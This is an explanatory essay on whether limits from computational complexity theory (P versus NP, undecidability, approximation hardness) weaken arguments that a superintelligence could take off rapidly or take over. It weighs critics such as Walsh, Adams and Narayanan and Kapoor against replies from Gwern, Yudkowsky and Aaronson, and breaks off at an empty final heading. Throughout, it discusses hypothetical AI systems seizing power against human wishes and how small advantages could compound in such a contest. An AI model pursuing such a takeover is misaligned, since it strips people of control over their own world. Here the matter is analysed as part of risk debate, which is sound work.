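# Which AI risk arguments survive if superintelligence cannot solve computationally hard problems

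## What computational limits rule out and what they leave open

Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many ordinary tasks, such as planning delivery routes or timetabling exams, researchers know no method that always finds the best answer and stays practical at large sizes, and most of them think no such method exists. Some critics of AI risk argue that a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought) would face the same obstacles. They conclude that a runaway takeoff from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is implausible. They say the same of a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world's main sources of power against human wishes.

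If the critics are right that no machine can solve these problems efficiently, which fears about superintelligence survive depends largely on what the theorems rule out. They rule out less than the phrase "computationally hard" suggests.

### Route planning, P and NP

Suppose a delivery company wants to find the shortest round trip for one van through a list of stops. Computer scientists call the general task the travelling salesman problem, and a particular list of forty addresses is one instance of it. The number of possible orders grows very quickly as the list gets longer. The essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* puts it at over 3 million for 10 stops, and for 15 it is about 1.3 trillion.

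Some questions about the van are still easy. A navigation program can find the quickest road from one stop to the next with an amount of computation that grows only as a modest power of the map's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can always answer with computation that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Complexity theorists use P as their working definition of "efficient". In looser, practical terms, a problem is tractable if a realistic amount of computation can still solve it as it grows, and intractable if not.

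Another question is whether any round trip through all the stops is shorter than 500 kilometres. No one knows an efficient way to answer this for every list of stops. But if a colleague produces a 480-kilometre route, anyone can confirm the "yes" by adding up the legs. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a machine can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that any problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

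Route planning is also NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof gives a fast procedure for converting any NP problem, such as exam timetabling or a giant sudoku, into a route-planning question with the same answer. An efficient method for all route-planning instances would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently.

Undecidability is a stricter barrier than NP-hardness. The van has only finitely many routes, so a program given enough time will find the shortest one. A problem is undecidable when no program can give a correct yes or no in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936, when he proved that no program can take the code of any program and always determine whether it will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Faster hardware helps with NP-hard problems,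 though often very little, but it cannot make an undecidable problem solvable.

### What a million times more computing power buys

If each added yes-or-no variable doubles the computation a search needs, a machine a million times more powerful can handle about 20 more variables, because a million is close to 2^20. The gain is the same whether the original machine could handle 50 variables or 500. If the computation grows as the cube of the problem's size, the more powerful machine can handle problems 100 times larger, because 100^3 is a million.

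| How the cost grows | Largest feasible size before | Largest feasible size with a million times the power |
|---|---|---|
| As the square of the size | 50 | 50,000 |
| As the cube of the size | 50 | 5,000 |
| Doubles with each added variable | 50 | about 70 |
| Trying every order of stops | 15 | 19 |

Trying every order is the crudest way to plan a route, and the millionfold increase in computing power lets it handle four more stops. The best methods are guaranteed to take no more than roughly 2^n steps for n stops, so they gain about 20. Better algorithms can improve such figures, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. For subset sum, the task of picking numbers from a list to hit an exact total, the well-known guarantee is about 2^(n/2) steps, so a million times more power allows the list to be about 40 numbers longer. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a method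 from October 2026 that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, which raises that gain to about 41.

The essay on everyday problems treats "NP-hard" as meaning "takes exponential time", which goes further than the definition. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would show only that the running time grows faster than every fixed power of the input size. This difference began to matter in October 2026. OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which many researchers had worked from since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each on three of the variables. It held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's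 algorithm is of the order of n · log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n.

OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the OpenAI paper's parameters that the algorithm is a plain search through every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later. OpenAI's algorithm also gives nothing new for route planning, because translating routes into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The doubling search remains a fair picture of the computation needed to guarantee an answer at sizes anyone will meet.

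### What a hardness theorem leaves open

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out any efficient method that solves every instance of a problem exactly. It leaves open whether there are efficient methods for a particular instance, for the instances that typically come up, for finding nearly optimal answers, or for a related problem that would serve just as well.

Route planning shows that large instances of a hard problem can sometimes be solved exactly. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that researchers have found provably shortest tours for instances of up to 85,900 cities. The number of possible orders for that many stops has more than 386,000 digits, and even 2^n, where n is the number of cities, has nearly 26,000. The programs that found these tours took far fewer steps than either number. They use the geometry of a particular instance to rule out many routes at once, but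 there is no guarantee that this will work as well on another instance of the same size.

A worst-case result describes how a method performs on the hardest inputs, while an average-case result describes how it performs on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and the two can differ greatly. Programs that solve 3-SAT and related problems can handle planning problems with millions of variables and conditions, and engineers routinely use them in computer security and to check other software. Gwern's simplest example is sorting. Quicksort usually beats merge sort although its worst case is slower, but an attacker who can choose the inputs can force that worst case and severely slow a server. Who picks the inputs therefore matters, because a cipher's designer deliberately chooses hard instances, while a route planner works with customer addresses that nobody chose to be difficult.

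Accepting a slightly worse solution often helps even more. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, that would add less than five kilometres. They could establish this without knowing the shortest tour, because a separate calculation gives a length that no tour can beat. Researchers find such tours with heuristics, methods that often work well but carry no guarantee. Eliminating the remaining fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation.

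Often nobody needs to solve the original problem. The delivery company can hire a second van or drop an awkward stop. Gwern mentions warehouses whose owners put lines or barcodes on the floor so that a robot with poor vision can always determine its location.

Such workarounds have limits. A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent objected to Gwern that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, that they arise naturally, and that they cannot always be avoided. The example was working out who wins a game of Go, and by how much, from a randomly chosen position. A typical case is probably infeasible to solve, perhaps even for a quantum computer built from the whole galaxy. Gwern replied that random Go positions do not arise naturally, and that an AI might control natural systems it cannot predict, such as the weather. The first point is much stronger than the second,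 because weather does arise naturally and nobody can yet control it.

### The theory as of December 2026

P versus NP was still open at the start of the month. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, treated it as unsolved on 28 November. Five days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The determinant, which has the same formula except that some terms have minus signs, can be computed within such a power. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. After the VP ≠ VNP news, he put it at 96 percent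 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A day later he wrote, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

On 6 October, OpenAI released the result that bears most directly on approximate answers, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns networks of variables in which the value at one end of each link fixes the value that the other end must take. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some assignment satisfies almost all of these constraints from networks in which every assignment fails almost all of them.

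Aaronson's *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* explained, years before the proof, that the conjecture implies a limit for dozens of optimization problems. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get closer to the best answer than a known technique, semidefinite programming, already does. One of these problems is maximum cut, which asks for a division of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of links, and guaranteeing 88 percent is now known to be NP-hard. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI's paper also has direct proofs for maximum cut and similar constraint problems that do not rely on the conjecture.

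The theorem rules out some approximation guarantees, but only those that must hold on every input. It does not change how well heuristics perform on ordinary inputs. The limit on guaranteed accuracy also varies by problem. For stops on a flat map with straight-line distances, efficient methods can guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest, though the running time climbs steeply as the percentage shrinks.

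Quantum computers do not remove these limits. They cannot try all routes at once and read off the best, and the general quantum search method only cuts 2^n steps to about 2^(n/2). Whether they might still be enormously faster on typical, patternless inputs had been an open question. On 6 November, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, had settled it.

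If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture was that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit with a sizeable influence on its value. The new proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/d^6 for degree d. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, find and read the most influential remaining one, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. It can then predict the quantum algorithm's answer. On most inputs the number of reads stays within a fixed power of T, which rules out an exponential advantage.

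Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, warns against reading too much into the theorem, which covers yes-or-no questions about random bits. It doesn't affect the simulation of physics and chemistry, or Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers by exploiting a repeating pattern. For search problems, where the answer is an object rather than a yes or no, exponential quantum gains are possible even on random inputs.

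### Two forms of the hardness assumption

Arguments from complexity to AI risk tend to shift between a basic hardness assumption and a much stronger one. The basic assumption is that no machine, classical or quantum, efficiently solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. This goes a little beyond P ≠ NP, which concerns only classical machines, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle it completely. The case for the quantum part rests mostly on the long failure to find an efficient quantum method. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) reviewed proposals for solving such problems using physical processes, from soap bubbles to time travel, and did not believe that any would work efficiently. Few experts would dispute the basic assumption, and it is compatible with every solved tour and every working heuristic described above.

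The strong form is that the instances that matter in design, prediction and code-breaking are also intractable, even approximately. This does not follow from the basic form, because P ≠ NP could hold while nearly every instance that an engineer or a forecaster meets is easy. P ≠ NP would not even establish that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and encryption depends on them. The Unique Games theorem gives the strong form some support, but only for worst-case inputs. The strong form also combines separate claims, any of which could fail alone. At the end of November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Now It Can Be Told* that some structured-lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum machines, a result that does not affect P versus NP.

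The basic form is well supported but rules out very little. A critic who wants to rule out a great deal needs the strong form, and would have to defend it separately for each ability in question, from breaking into computers to planning years ahead. The sections that follow therefore state which form each conclusion depends on.

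## The case that hard problems keep AI from becoming dangerous

Several computer scientists and technologists think that hard problems would hold back even a superintelligence. The most explicit version of their argument comes from an opponent, Gwern, who reconstructed it in order to attack it. It has five premises:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
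2. No agent can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals do.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward in the real world.
5. Slightly greater rewards make only a small difference in the long run.

It follows that an AI that became the best agent in the world would have little effect on it. To extend this conclusion to AI as a whole, the argument must also assume that many AIs with small effects have a small effect together. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows if all of this is true. Danger is not part of the argument, but the argument bears on whether AI could take over. AI systems would have to defeat billions of people with their own computers and armies, and a slight advantage would probably not be enough.

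### Limits that apply to any solver

Gwern's examples of hard tasks include playing Go, proving theorems, training neural networks and choosing actions when the agent can see only part of its situation. Someone who thinks such tasks are everywhere can predict limits on AI without knowing how future systems will work. Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI research lab when it started, bases his case on this reasoning in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He points out that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate bounds on it, because the word has no technical definition, though abbreviations such as ASI (artificial superintelligence) make it sound as if it had one. Hardness, by contrast, is a defined property of a problem. It covers every possible way of solving that problem on any machine that works like the computers we know how to design, including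 AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Adams complains that in most takeover scenarios the machine has godlike computational powers from the outset, and the debate then moves on to whether it could seize the power grid or coerce a student into mixing dangerous chemicals. He argues that hard problems come up so often in ordinary settings that they will probably constrain an AI just as they constrain people, and that engineers could also deliberately use them to build barriers. He concludes that anyone who wants to nationalise the industry or ban whole branches of computing research should offer an argument at least as rigorous as complexity theory. He does not claim to have derived AI's harmlessness from complexity theory, and he acknowledges that hardness in this sense rests on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved.

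Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, notes in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. Yet solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly is still impractical for systems of more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and the fastest of these, whose computation grows with the square of the system's size, are also the least accurate. An AI designing a new material would often have to accept a quick answer that might be wrong because it could not compute the exact one. Naam extends the point to the design of minds, where he expects each round of self-improvement to gain less than the one before. Protein folding was another of his examples, but it is now a weaker one than exact quantum chemistry because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters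 Are Here* notes, AI far surpasses people at it.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, says theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. He thinks intelligence is a huge collection of tasks that vary widely in complexity, so progress on some tells us little about the rest. He infers that people who work at the edge of computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 make this claim about jobs harder to defend for mathematicians, though the impossibility results behind it still hold. Myhrvold dismisses the danger itself without using complexity theory. According to The Letter Two's *Microsoft’s First CTO Says AI Is ‘Three to Five Miracles’ Away* (2025), he compared stories about AI overlords to Sauron in *The Lord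 of the Rings*, who excites readers but does not make them feel personally threatened.

### Why exponential progress may not be enough

Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential improvement in computers and algorithms, which a believer in runaway AI might cite in reply, cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows even faster. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. A search whose work doubles with each added variable can then handle one more variable every two years. The work of trying every order of stops on a delivery route grows faster. Going from 19 stops to 20 multiplies it by 20, which takes nearly nine years of doublings to match, and going from 49 to 50 takes more than eleven. Each added stop therefore takes longer to reach, even though the hardware keeps improving at the same rate. No improvement in performance helps with undecidable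 problems.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, grants that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI often gets by with heuristics. But he argues that heuristics also have limits, and that there will be classes of problems that a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, "even approximately". He gives no example, but the Unique Games theorem of October 2026 now provides several, including maximum cut. The theorem covers only worst-case guarantees, so it supports Walsh's claim about some classes of problems but doesn't show that the cases people care about belong to them.

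Walsh draws a narrower conclusion than the five-premise argument. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that it would improve exponentially by redesigning itself, and thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves, "painfully". If he is right, a sudden takeoff is unlikely, but a superhuman AI that arrived gradually could still take over.

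### From better answers to bigger consequences

The evidence that small gains in problem-solving bring small rewards comes from experience, because hardness theorems do not deal with rewards. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made the case using chess. Elo points measure players' strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line while the computing power and the algorithms behind them improved exponentially. Each further gain of 100 points therefore required multiplying resources again.

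The post gives a similar account of computing in general. Computing power improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but society changed gradually because computers improve things people value, like health, only indirectly and with sharply diminishing returns. Compounding also doesn't always lead to an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. The post concludes that if designing better machines resembles chess, machine intelligence would grow at barely more than a linear rate. The author, who had studied complexity theory, found this "very plausible" but did not claim to know it, and left the burden of proof with those who predict an explosion.

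Walsh cites another source of diminishing returns, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". Allen suggested that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. An AI could keep improving and still make slower progress if the questions got harder more quickly than it got better at answering them.

### Too many plans for a single-minded AI

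Many takeover scenarios assume that an AI with almost any final goal, even making paperclips, would seek power and remove whatever stood in its way. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that computational limits rule out such a single-minded agent, because it would have to judge every possible plan by its effect on that goal, and the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. A computer made from every particle in the universe could not examine them all, so faster hardware does not solve the problem.

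Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks people cope with the vast number of possible actions because their evolved and learned values rule out most of them before they are considered. Language models do something similar when they choose plausible next words. They learned what is plausible from human writing, and he argues that they absorbed human values with it. A model asked to maximise paperclip production would not propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. On this view, an AI flexible enough to deal with the real world could not also be driven by a single crude goal. The argument assumes both that there are too many possibilities to search and that any shortcut through them brings human values with it.

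### Ceilings that computing power cannot raise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reach a related conclusion without using hardness theorems. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI will leave people far behind in most real-world thinking, especially if those people have AI to help them. They make two specific predictions:

- **Forecasting:** AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of people, and especially for those with simple automated tools.
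- **Persuasion:** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, on the same terms, at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

They admit that the predictions need to be more precise. It is unclear how much to allow for small human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading people, or poor calibration, where events a forecaster calls 80 percent likely happen more or less often than that.

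Their reason is that such tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to that limit. Suppose an election is a 70–30 contest given everything anyone could find out beforehand. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability of a win and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. Over many such elections, a perfect forecaster would say the favorite has a 70 percent chance and average 0.21, while a trained person who says 65 percent would average 0.2125. A superintelligence could therefore improve on the trained person's average by at most 0.0025.

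Whether trained people really are that close to the limit is an empirical question. In the summer of 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged the best forecasting bots and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart, which is consistent with the prediction. The blog's author generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive refutation of the prediction, and expected the answer to become clear within two years. Randomness is a less natural explanation for a limit on persuasion, which would have to come largely from people's resistance to acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give little weight to experiments in which subjects give up nothing by agreeing, or only a £20 bonus that goes to charity.

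If they are right, AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and will be much easier to control. But their reasoning is hard to reconcile with the five-premise argument. In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He thinks most tasks are not like chess. He and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people where computation is the bottleneck, which is where the complexity argument implies that AI's advantage will stay small.

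Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also say that an AI cannot overcome many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie in how people and institutions deploy it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) adds that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan wrote in a separate note that human control could break down if that process were fully automated.

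### Which parts depend on complexity theory

| What limits the AI | Who relies on it | What could raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable problems | Walsh | Nothing, if the method must always work |
| Intractable problems | Adams, Naam, Walsh | Better algorithms or an easier version of the problem; more computing power helps little |
| Too many possible plans | Heylighen | A good way of ignoring most of them |
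| Randomness in events | Narayanan and Kapoor | Nothing |
| Missing data | Narayanan | New observations and experiments |
| Rules, institutions and oversight | Narayanan and Kapoor | Decisions by people |

Only undecidability and intractability come from the theory of computation. The undecidability results are proved without any hardness assumption. The five-premise argument depends on the strong form of the hardness assumption, because it concerns the tasks an agent actually encounters. It also depends on the claim that small gains stay small, which complexity theory cannot establish.

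Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions don't depend on either form of the assumption. An efficient method for every NP-hard problem would disprove the premise that agents can solve such problems only at small sizes, but it would not make a 70–30 election more predictable. Missing data is a different obstacle from randomness, because an AI that obtained better polls might find that the election was really 90–10.

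## The case that dangerous acts do not require solving hard problems

Some of the best-known arguments for AI risk already assume that no machine can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warned early about superintelligence, examined how much an AI could gain by investing in its own improvement. A reader on the forum LessWrong said the report needed more complexity theory. The reader thought Yudkowsky was relying on two claims that needed justification, that the problems on the way to an intelligence explosion are all "easy in principle but hard in practice" and that they are too small for growth rates to matter.

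Yudkowsky replied that he took P ≠ NP as a background assumption and had never thought superintelligences could solve NP-hard problems. His model of an intelligence explosion did not include anyone "trying to do anything NP-hard at any point", except at trivial sizes such as N = 20. He already expected a rapid takeoff on that assumption, so a proof that P = NP would change little. His reply answers the objection that his scenario needs impossible computation, but it doesn't justify his model or his expectation of a rapid takeoff, because the model could leave out hard problems that a real AI would run into.

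Later in the discussion, he said that the idea that an AI would have to solve large, hard cases of NP-hard problems struck him as exotic, because all known intelligence and all known physical processes manage without doing so. Another reader pointed out that physical processes start from some arrangement of matter and run forward, while a designer has to find an arrangement that will produce a desired result. That search can be intractable even when running the process forward is easy. Evolution and human engineers do find useful designs, but these are good rather than optimal, and they don't show that an AI could find every design it might want.

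### Better heuristics than ours

Scott Aaronson makes the argument more generally in a passage that Gwern quotes, probably from the survey announced in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*. He argues that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains too, so it would not show a difference between people and machines. Robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems efficiently, only be smarter than people, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

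Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives Walsh a similar answer in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He argues that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but an AI need not solve them to qualify as superintelligent, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that other kinds of machine, such as quantum computers, avoid most complexity limits. This second argument is much weaker, since nobody knows an efficient quantum method for NP-hard problems.

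If Aaronson is right, AI's advantage over people matters more than how far it falls short of perfection. Complexity theory doesn't determine the size of that advantage, which could be enormous or close to zero. Gwern replies to the five-premise argument mostly by arguing that the advantage could be large and that even a small one could matter.

### Gwern's reply to the five premises

Gwern disputes the first premise, that most tasks an agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder, on the grounds that few real tasks require what the hardness proofs rule out. A programmer can accept an approximation, change the problem, or exploit what is known about the inputs. Timsort, a widely used sorting method, is fast partly because real lists are often already somewhat ordered. Programs can also make random choices and repeat the calculation until an error is less likely than a hardware glitch. Randomness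 probably helps less than it seems to, because most complexity theorists expect that it never makes an intractable problem tractable.

Gwern cites a 2012 paper by the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen against the second premise, that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. Rintanen's program turned a planning problem about satellites into nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables with about 70 million conditions. It found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. The example shows that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, but it doesn't show that other large instances are easy, because this one was easy for its size.

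The third premise is that the best agent solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. According to Gwern, careful programming and specialised chips can improve performance by several orders of magnitude, enough to double the size of a feasible problem or multiply it by ten. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly running time grows with problem size. If running time doubles with each added variable, a thousandfold speedup allows only about ten more variables, so faster hardware does not refute the third premise for that kind of search.

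Better heuristics are a more serious challenge to the idea that hard problems protect people. In the passage where Myhrvold said hard problems would keep people in work, he also mentioned that AI already played chess and Go at superhuman levels. Gwern points out that these games are hard in the same way as the problems that were supposed to protect people. Perfect play becomes intractable for both humans and programs as the board grows, but programs overtook the best humans without playing perfectly.

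Even the best human players left a lot of room for improvement in chess and Go. The economist Tyler Cowen reported in 2013 that top grandmasters, except at their very best, were lucky to choose the move recommended by the chess program Rybka 55 percent of the time. A 2021 study found that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning per move. We can't infer from games how much room for improvement there is in other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is very little in election forecasting, and nothing in complexity theory contradicts them.

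### What an edge is worth

The fourth premise is that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards. But in a contest, a slight lead may win everything, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. Gwern also mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. If a company keeps 3 percent of its revenue as profit and better planning cuts its total costs by 1.5 percent, its profit rises by nearly half.

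Gwern's most detailed example is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak Elo rating of 2882, and Komodo, a leading program in 2016, rated 3358. Elo's formula for the stronger player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

Gwern's printed formula lacks the "1 +", but the answer is right. If there are no draws and the games are independent, Carlsen wins about 6 percent of games, or one in 16 or 17, while Gwern says one in 20. His chance of winning the three games he needs to take a best-of-five match is about 0.2 percent, so Komodo loses roughly one match in 500, as Gwern says.

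Draws would make Komodo even less likely to lose a match. A draw counts as half a point, so an expected score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88 percent of games and draws the rest. It would then never lose a match, and would tie only if all five games were drawn, about once in 38,000 matches. The ratings are a bigger source of uncertainty, because Komodo's came mainly from games against other programs and may not be directly comparable with Carlsen's.

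The example shows that a match magnifies an advantage, but a 476-point advantage is already large. The Princeton post used steps of 100 points, which give the stronger player 64 percent of games. Without draws, that player wins a best-of-five match about 75 percent of the time and needs a match of about 67 games to win more than 99 percent of the time. A small advantage is therefore decisive mostly when the same kind of contest is repeated many times. An AI with only one chance to seize power would gain little from this effect.

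Gwern also uses repetition to answer the fifth premise, that slightly greater rewards make only a small long-term difference. Many outcomes depend on a long chain of steps, any of which can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 100-step plan about 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 37 percent of the time. Gwern sees the same pattern in human lives, where intelligence has little to do with most daily decisions but correlates strongly with long-term outcomes.

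However, compounding does not always favour the AI. It can be very slow, as with the Princeton post's savings account, and an edge stops compounding if rivals copy it or join forces against whoever holds it. Gwern shows that the fifth premise can fail, but whether it does depends on the contest.

The five-premise argument also depends on the assumption that the combined effect of many AIs is small if each has a small effect. Gwern rejects this assumption because people could run enormous numbers of human-level AI systems, even if none solved harder problems than a person can.

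Gwern's broadest evidence comes from brains. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet humans remade the planet and drove many species to extinction, so computation can have diminishing returns and still have enormous consequences. But it is hard to know how much of that power comes from individual brains. The AI researcher François Chollet, in an essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, argued that most intelligence lies in culture. Aaronson found some of the essay's criticisms valuable but thought it came nowhere near proving the impossibility its title claimed.

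### The mathematical model and the task

Max H, a LessWrong contributor, argues in *10 quick takes about AGI* that NP-hardness proofs apply to a mathematical model of a task, and that the model often requires more than the task does. A person or an AI usually faces one particular case, and may be able to exploit some regularity in it or avoid solving it.

Airline scheduling, for example, is NP-hard in most mathematical formulations. Airlines put a lot of effort into heuristics that probably don't find the best timetable, but they can still operate because they only need a timetable that makes money.

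Max H applies the point to the claim that ideal utility maximisation, meaning always choosing the action with the best expected results, is intractable. The claim may be true, but to establish a limit on a real AI, someone must also show that the AI would need to come close to the ideal. Heylighen tries to supply this step, but his claim that workable shortcuts bring human values with them is about how AI systems learn and would need its own evidence.

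A reader asked whether the huge number of possible combinations might still limit intelligence, since finding the best answer eventually requires trial and error. Max H agreed that some practical problems might have such a limit, and expected some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence. But an uncrackable bitcoin wallet would not matter much if the superintelligence could take the owner and the computer apart atom by atom. Developing that technology might itself involve an intractable problem. Max H thought that people's success in designing engines and computer chips was at least weak evidence against this, because someone who didn't know that modern chips existed might have guessed that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error. The evidence is weak because it comes from designs that worked, and it is much harder to count the ones that nobody could make work.

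### Problems that are hard in practice too

The complexity theorist lazygraduatestudent accepts that worst cases and constant factors are well-known objections to arguments from complexity, but thinks Gwern goes too far. The theorist's examples of problems that are hard in practice as well as in theory include airline scheduling, proving theorems and finding bugs in software. An AI might also be unable to predict accurately how the world would respond to its political moves.

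The theorist argued that many of the hardest problems can't be used in cryptography, because a cipher must be hard for an eavesdropper to break but easy for anyone with the key to read. This was a reply to the objection that few natural problems could be as hard as those cryptographers design to be unsolvable.

Even so, lazygraduatestudent does not conclude that AI is safe. An AI that could never work out the outcome of a Go position under perfect play could still beat people at Go every time, and "if the task is hard, humans can't do it either". Gwern thought this reply incomplete, because people and AI might then be equally stuck. This is a good objection, because a hard task favours an AI only if the AI's imperfect methods are better than ours, and that has to be established task by task.

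The list of hard problems also shows that we can predict little about particular cases from a general result. No program can decide every mathematical statement, but AI produced the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026.

One of Gwern's defenders on LessWrong went further than Gwern and claimed that a problem's complexity class is approximately zero evidence about anything. A commenter replied that it is often quite good evidence. The time needed to sort a list grows slowly with its length, which is a strong reason to expect sorting to be easy, and the known difficulty of simulating quantum mechanics is a strong reason to expect trouble there. The defender withdrew the claim and settled for a weaker one that is much easier to defend, that the complexity class is some evidence but usually not enough without two or three further assumptions.

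### How far the rebuttal reaches

Gwern's case is very strong against arguments that rely only on the basic hardness assumption, because that assumption allows every heuristic and approximation described here. The strong form of the assumption would defeat most of the reply to the first premise, because it makes the instances that matter intractable to solve even approximately. Aaronson's point would still apply to contests in which everyone's answers are poor and the least bad one wins, but not to problems where a near miss is worthless, such as guessing a password with one character wrong.

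Gwern says that any one of the objections, if true, refutes the five-premise argument. That is logically right, but refuting an argument that AI will be weak does not show that it will be strong. No theorem forbids controlling the weather, yet nobody can do it. Gwern also says that establishing a real limit on AI would require an analysis that connects the performance of algorithms to success at actual tasks, then to the resources an AI could obtain, and finally to economic or military results. Showing that an AI would be dangerous requires the same analysis. The result will differ between breaking into a computer, where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, and predicting an election, where even a perfect forecaster may be only slightly better than a trained person.

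## The case that limits make a takeover slower and easier to notice

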